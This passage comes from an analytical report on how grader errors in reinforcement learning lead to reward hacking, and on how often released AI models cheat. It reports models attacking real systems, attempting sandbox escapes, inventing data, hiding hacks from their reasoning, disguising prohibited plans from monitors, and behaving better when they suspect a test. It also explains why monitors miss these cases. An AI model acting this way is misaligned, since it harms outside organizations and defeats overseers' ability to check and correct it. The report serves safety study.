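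Anthropic identified two underlying habits. One was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

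#### Evidence that reward hacking contributed

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some of its models try to escape their sandboxes more than others. Its best evidence comes from a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on hackable environments. Researchers put this variant and eight production models through a simplified version of another 2026 incident, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. The only way to succeed at the task was to attack a simulated Hugging Face. The variant did so in 38 percent of runs, and none of the production models did.

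Training transcripts contain milder versions of the same reasoning. Anthropic used a language model to classify training episodes from recent models, and it flagged about 2 to 4 percent for biased reasoning. In many of the flagged episodes, the model being trained had done something the designers did not intend. In 42 percent of those flagged from Mythos 5, the model had reasoned along the lines of "the tests won't check this".

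In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by reasoning that a website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks with faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, reset other accounts or invented data to finish the tasks. The websites in training were indeed simulated, and the model may have learned to assume the same elsewhere.

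#### Evidence against that explanation

Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, as it should have if training had rewarded it. In Mythos 5, the share of episodes flagged by a classifier fell from 3.4 percent early in RL to 2.0 percent late in RL, and in three other models it stayed roughly flat. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. These figures don't rule out a role for rewards, because the classifier caught mostly mild cases and Anthropic doesn't know how closely those relate to the severe reasoning in the incident.

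The Hugging Face test shows that training on hacks can make a model willing to attack, but Mythos 5 never attacked in that test, even though it had attacked real systems during its own evaluation. Whatever made it reckless in that evaluation evidently differed from what the variant learned by training on hacks. Other researchers have also trained Kimi and GPT-OSS models to hack coding tasks and seen little misalignment beyond those tasks.

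Anthropic built two more tests with an automated auditor that tries to bring out bad behavior. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and the other was a set of ordinary computing tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
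|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic believes that removing exploitable training environments helped its newer models, and the escape attempts fit that explanation. The harmful actions fit it less well, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took them more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did. However, the two newest models took them only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates are hard to interpret.

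Part of the problem may have arisen because Anthropic left out training environments in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

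A later experiment supports this view. Starting from a checkpoint midway through the RL of Mythos 5, Anthropic trained a copy with a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the checkpoint's reasoning averaged 5.2, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy. Either a grader that accepts hacks or a training set that never rewards giving up could produce a model that won't stop, and this experiment tests only the effect of the training set.

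Some of the behavior also depended on the situation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. For Opus 4.7, a notice on the real company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate of further engagement from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading data.

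#### What the checks missed

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were production models, so the habits were still present at release, although the incidents occurred in tests without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Its audits before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real.

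One of its monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident as well. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. A model can also leave a hack out of its reasoning, as Google's run showed.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them in July 2026. It found the fourth in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group that is now investigating all four. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, expanded its alignment training, fixed or removed many of the faulty training environments, and installed monitors that can stop a run when a model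 probes its sandbox. Because Anthropic made so many changes at once, better behavior in future models will not show which of the suspected causes mattered.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

Developers choose which cases to publish, so these four don't show how often grader errors lead to unwanted habits. Developers may never publish an investigation that finds no cause. Anthropic's decision to publish an inconclusive account is unusual, and that account concerned break-ins that affected outside companies.

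Published cases also tend to involve habits that are easy to spot. "Goblin" is a single word, so OpenAI could count it in user traffic, compare rewards for outputs with and without it, and search the fine-tuning data for it. Sycophancy has no such marker, and OpenAI recognized it only after the update had reached users. To measure biased reasoning, Anthropic had to use language models as classifiers, and it warns against taking the absolute rates they produce at face value. A model that slightly overstated its confidence, or skipped checks that users rarely look at, could do more harm than one that mentioned goblins, but might never prompt an investigation.

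A developer who starts from a habit and compares it with dozens of reward signals is likely to find some that favor it by chance. OpenAI's result is fairly convincing because the same signal favored creature words in most of the datasets, but few habits are as easy to test.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more systematic approach called trait selection decomposition, which measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. A developer could use such measurements to compare competing explanations, such as the two for Mythos 5, on the same scale. The developer would still have to choose which traits to measure, and so could miss a habit that nobody had thought of.

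## How often grader errors occur and reach released models

Estimating how common the problem is requires counting errors across many outputs and training runs, including runs where nothing went wrong. Researchers and developers have published many percentages about grader errors and cheating, but these have different denominators and often measure different things.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

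| Rate | Calculation | What the published figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per graded output | Wrong verdicts ÷ all outputs graded | Research graders and LLM judges, on outputs that researchers chose |
| Errors among accepted outputs | Bad outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted | Public benchmarks and a few research datasets |
| Hacking episodes in training | Episodes with a hack ÷ all training episodes | Indirect measures from a few developers |
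| Cheating by the released model | Runs with cheating ÷ all runs | Many models, mostly on tasks that offer a way to cheat |

The false-positive rate is measured only on bad outputs, as the share that a grader accepts. The judges that accepted empty answers two-thirds of the time had a high false-positive rate on those answers, but we can't infer from this how often they would make errors on a normal mix of answers.

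These rates can differ widely even within one set of runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each, for a total of 506 runs under the basic prompt. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but only 26.1 percent of runs passed without cheating. In the others, models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files belonging to the test system. That works out at about 210 passes, of which 78 involved cheating. If the grader accepted every honest solution, then

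- errors per graded output: 78 ÷ 506 ≈ 15 percent
- false-positive rate: 78 ÷ 374 ≈ 21 percent
- errors among accepted outputs: 78 ÷ 210 ≈ 37 percent

Kouremetis also reports a "cheat propensity" of 33.0 percent. This is more than twice the 15 percent of runs that passed by cheating, presumably because many attempts to cheat failed.

### How many accepted solutions are wrong

Errors among accepted outputs matter most for training, because the model learns to repeat those outputs. The published figures range from about 1 percent to more than 70 percent.

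The low figure, 1.2 percent, is the share of hacks among the 15,599 accepted solutions in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, all of which were checked exactly. The high figure, 72 percent, comes from Zhou's self-play experiment on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model got about 20 percent of answers right, and its judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong ones. So for every 20 correct answers, the judge accepted about 52 wrong ones, which made 72 percent of the accepted answers wrong. Zhou had made the task artificially hard, and the judge had no reference answer.

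Figures for agents fall between these. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), reports that 16 percent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

Kouremetis's 37 percent is about ten times what earlier audits had led people to expect. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks, and a study called Meerkat had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The gap between these two earlier figures is smaller than it looks, because NIST's is a share of all logs and Meerkat's is a share of successes. They would describe the same amount of cheating if 9 percent of the logs had been successes and all the cheating had worked. Newer models may cheat more, and the models in Kouremetis's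 study could also look up answers online, which a training environment without internet access would prevent.

The result of an audit also depends on how the auditors detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built coding tasks in which an agent could easily hard-code the expected results or edit the test files. They compared three detection methods (hidden tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files) and verified them against human review. The LLM judge worked very well when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little. An honest program with a bug also fails hidden tests, so failing them does not prove cheating.

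Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and LLM judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants a known exploit in each task, so that a program can record every time an agent uses it. This gives an exact count, but only of the planted exploit. Developers could also look for weaknesses before running any model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, derived eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and turned them into a checklist for designers of agent benchmarks. The checklist can show that a grader is exploitable, but not how often a model exploits it.

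None of these figures describes a grader that a developer used to train a released model. OpenAI came closer when it audited the reward that led its models to use creature words, but it counted the datasets in which the reward favored those words and gave no error rate for outputs.

### What developers report about training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document published with the model, reports that the model showed awareness of a grader in roughly 5 percent of sampled RL episodes. A model can be aware of a grader and still solve the task honestly, and it can earn reward for a wrong answer without being aware of any grader, so the grader error rate could be much higher or lower than 5 percent. Anthropic's monitor may also miss some cases of awareness and flag others wrongly.

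The system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, is more directly relevant. As Højmark and colleagues summarize it, the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and this could affect its behavior. They also cite OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 as evidence that models in training reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. These findings make hacking in training more plausible, but they don't show how often it succeeded.

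Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents came closer to measuring how often bad episodes occur. It found biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 percent of training episodes, and misconduct that Mythos 5 excused by calling its surroundings simulated in about one episode in 4,000. But biased reasoning is not the same as a hack, and Anthropic did not say how many of these episodes earned a high reward.

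Google's figures for Gemini 4 Argon do concern hacking, but they don't show how common it was. Google found that the share of hacks the model left out of its reasoning more than tripled, which could happen with 500 hacks in total or with 500,000. Likewise, the 26 percent increase in solution features associated with hacking could mean a rise from 1 to 1.26 percent of solutions or from 20 to 25.2 percent.

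Developers sometimes disclose that a production run rewarded the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a production run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behavior. This case shows that such errors can happen at a careful company, but estimating how often they happen would require knowing how many runs the company had examined.

### Cheating by Anthropic's automated researchers

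*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, counted cases of cheating by AI agents doing alignment research. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods to remove faults such as deception and sycophancy from small models. A separate program scored each trained model on safety benchmarks, and the agents competed on a leaderboard. One monitor had to approve the code before training, and another searched the full record afterwards, including the agents' reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reread everything the second monitor had flagged.

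The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Some cases involved more than one kind:

- In 26 cases, the agent re-ran the same method and hoped that random variation would give it a better score.
- In 10, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that the rules prohibited.

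Re-running a method is the mildest of these, and without those cases the count falls to 13, or 0.8 percent. It was also the only kind that worked. One re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

The 2.4 percent is the rate of attempted cheating by a finished model at work. It isn't the rate of hacking in training, because nobody was training the agents at the time, or the scoring program's error rate, because most of the attempts gained nothing. The true number of attempts could be higher, because Opus 4.8 reread only what the monitor had flagged and may share blind spots with the agents, which were copies of the same model. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more reward-seeking agent might manipulate the scoring or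 cherry-pick its best runs.

### How often released models cheat

On December 6, 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The story, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), had the tagline "The end of reward hacking?" It was based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1.

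Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

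The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a low score can hide a reliable exploit. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. The test also counts behavior other than gaming a grader. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A faulty grader in training is only one possible cause of this serious fault.

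Earlier tests produced a different ranking of developers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

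| Test | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, ordinary agent tasks | 20 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | 5 | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tool use | 13 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |

In the last of these tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero is a version of V3 with additional RL, so the difference suggests that RL contributed, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of grader errors from that of RL in general.

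A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of those who had seen such a cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen nothing. No training took place between these conditions. Because the same model's behavior can vary this much with its situation, a single figure from one test can't measure what it learned from its graders.

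User complaints are even harder to convert into a rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model labeled 217 of them, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. The site does not verify the reports, and nobody knows how many uninteresting sessions went unreported.

### Whether less cheating means a model learned less

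The simplest explanation for a low score such as GPT-6.2 Astra's, and one that may well be right, is that its developer fixed the graders or trained the model to be honest. Anthropic's newest models, for instance, tried to escape their sandboxes less often after the company removed exploitable environments from its training. The UK AI Security Institute also thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is.

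But a model can learn an exploit and rarely use it. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated until RL brought out what they had learned from the filtered data. Instructions can also suppress cheating without removing it. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt lowered the cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Warnings made four models cheat more often.

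Some cheating may be harder to detect. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that most models would not admit to cheating when the UK AI Security Institute asked them. Reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute exercise. Newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the incident. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness is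 the reason, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

A short period of RL on tasks with a known loophole would reveal more about what a model learned than testing the finished model alone, because it would let researchers measure how quickly cheating appears. A model that had already learned the exploit should start using it sooner than an otherwise identical model whose graders did not have the flaw.

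### What METR could check

Outsiders have had few opportunities to examine training itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. As one step in that argument, it states that the specific training processes were only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment.

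In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version leaves out. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but they had no training transcripts to sample, so they could not measure a grader's error rate or count hacks themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

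METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The unpublished examples also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters to anyone who relies on developers' own counts of hacking, because weak monitoring misses cases.

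METR's access has since improved. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, it received extensive non-public data, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information. That review covers a different question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto what they publish, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Evaluators with that access might be able to audit a sample of graded outputs.

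### What a clean sample can rule out

Even a perfect result from such an audit would leave room for many errors. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 million accepted outputs, and reviewers check 3,000 of them at random without finding a single error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

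(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1 percent

The reviewers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent, which allows up to 10,000 errors among the 10 million outputs. To lower the limit to 100 errors, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 20,000. The calculation also treats all errors alike, but 10,000 uses of one exploit could teach the model a habit, whereas 10,000 unrelated mistakes would probably do little harm. If the outputs came evenly from 100 environments, the sample would include only about 30 from each, and finding no errors in 30 outputs is compatible with an error rate of almost 10 percent in that environment.

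An exploit can also be so rare at first that a sample misses it. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09 percent of its answers before RL and cheated on most new problems afterwards. A random sample of 3,000 of those pre-RL answers would have had about a 7 percent chance of containing no attempts. Reviewers would be much more likely to catch the exploit if they sampled repeatedly during training.

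Small samples limit automated checks as well. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, which they tested partly with 200 instruction-following prompts. Scores on that test fell for all ten methods they reported, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed because 200 prompts were too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

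Searching every transcript is possible, but it introduces its own errors. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million. An initial filter works for events that leave an obvious trace, such as a public web address, but it could discard wrong answers that look right.

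### Figures that would settle the matter

To show how often grader errors give its released models unwanted traits, a developer would have to publish:

1. The false-positive and false-negative rates of each grader on random samples of the outputs it actually graded, for each type of task and at several points in training, along with the sample sizes and how reviewers established the correct verdict.
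2. The number of outputs each grader accepted, the share that reviewers found to be wrong, and how many of those errors were of the same kind.
3. The share of RL episodes that contained a hack and the share in which the hack earned a high reward, together with an estimate of how many hacks the monitor missed.
4. The number of training runs examined, including those in which nothing went wrong.
5. The rate of cheating before RL, after RL and at release, on the same tasks, with an estimate of how often the model suspected a test.
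6. The rate of cheating in a random sample of ordinary use.
7. The results of training an otherwise identical model with repaired graders, including tests of honesty and other behavior on tasks that no grader scored.
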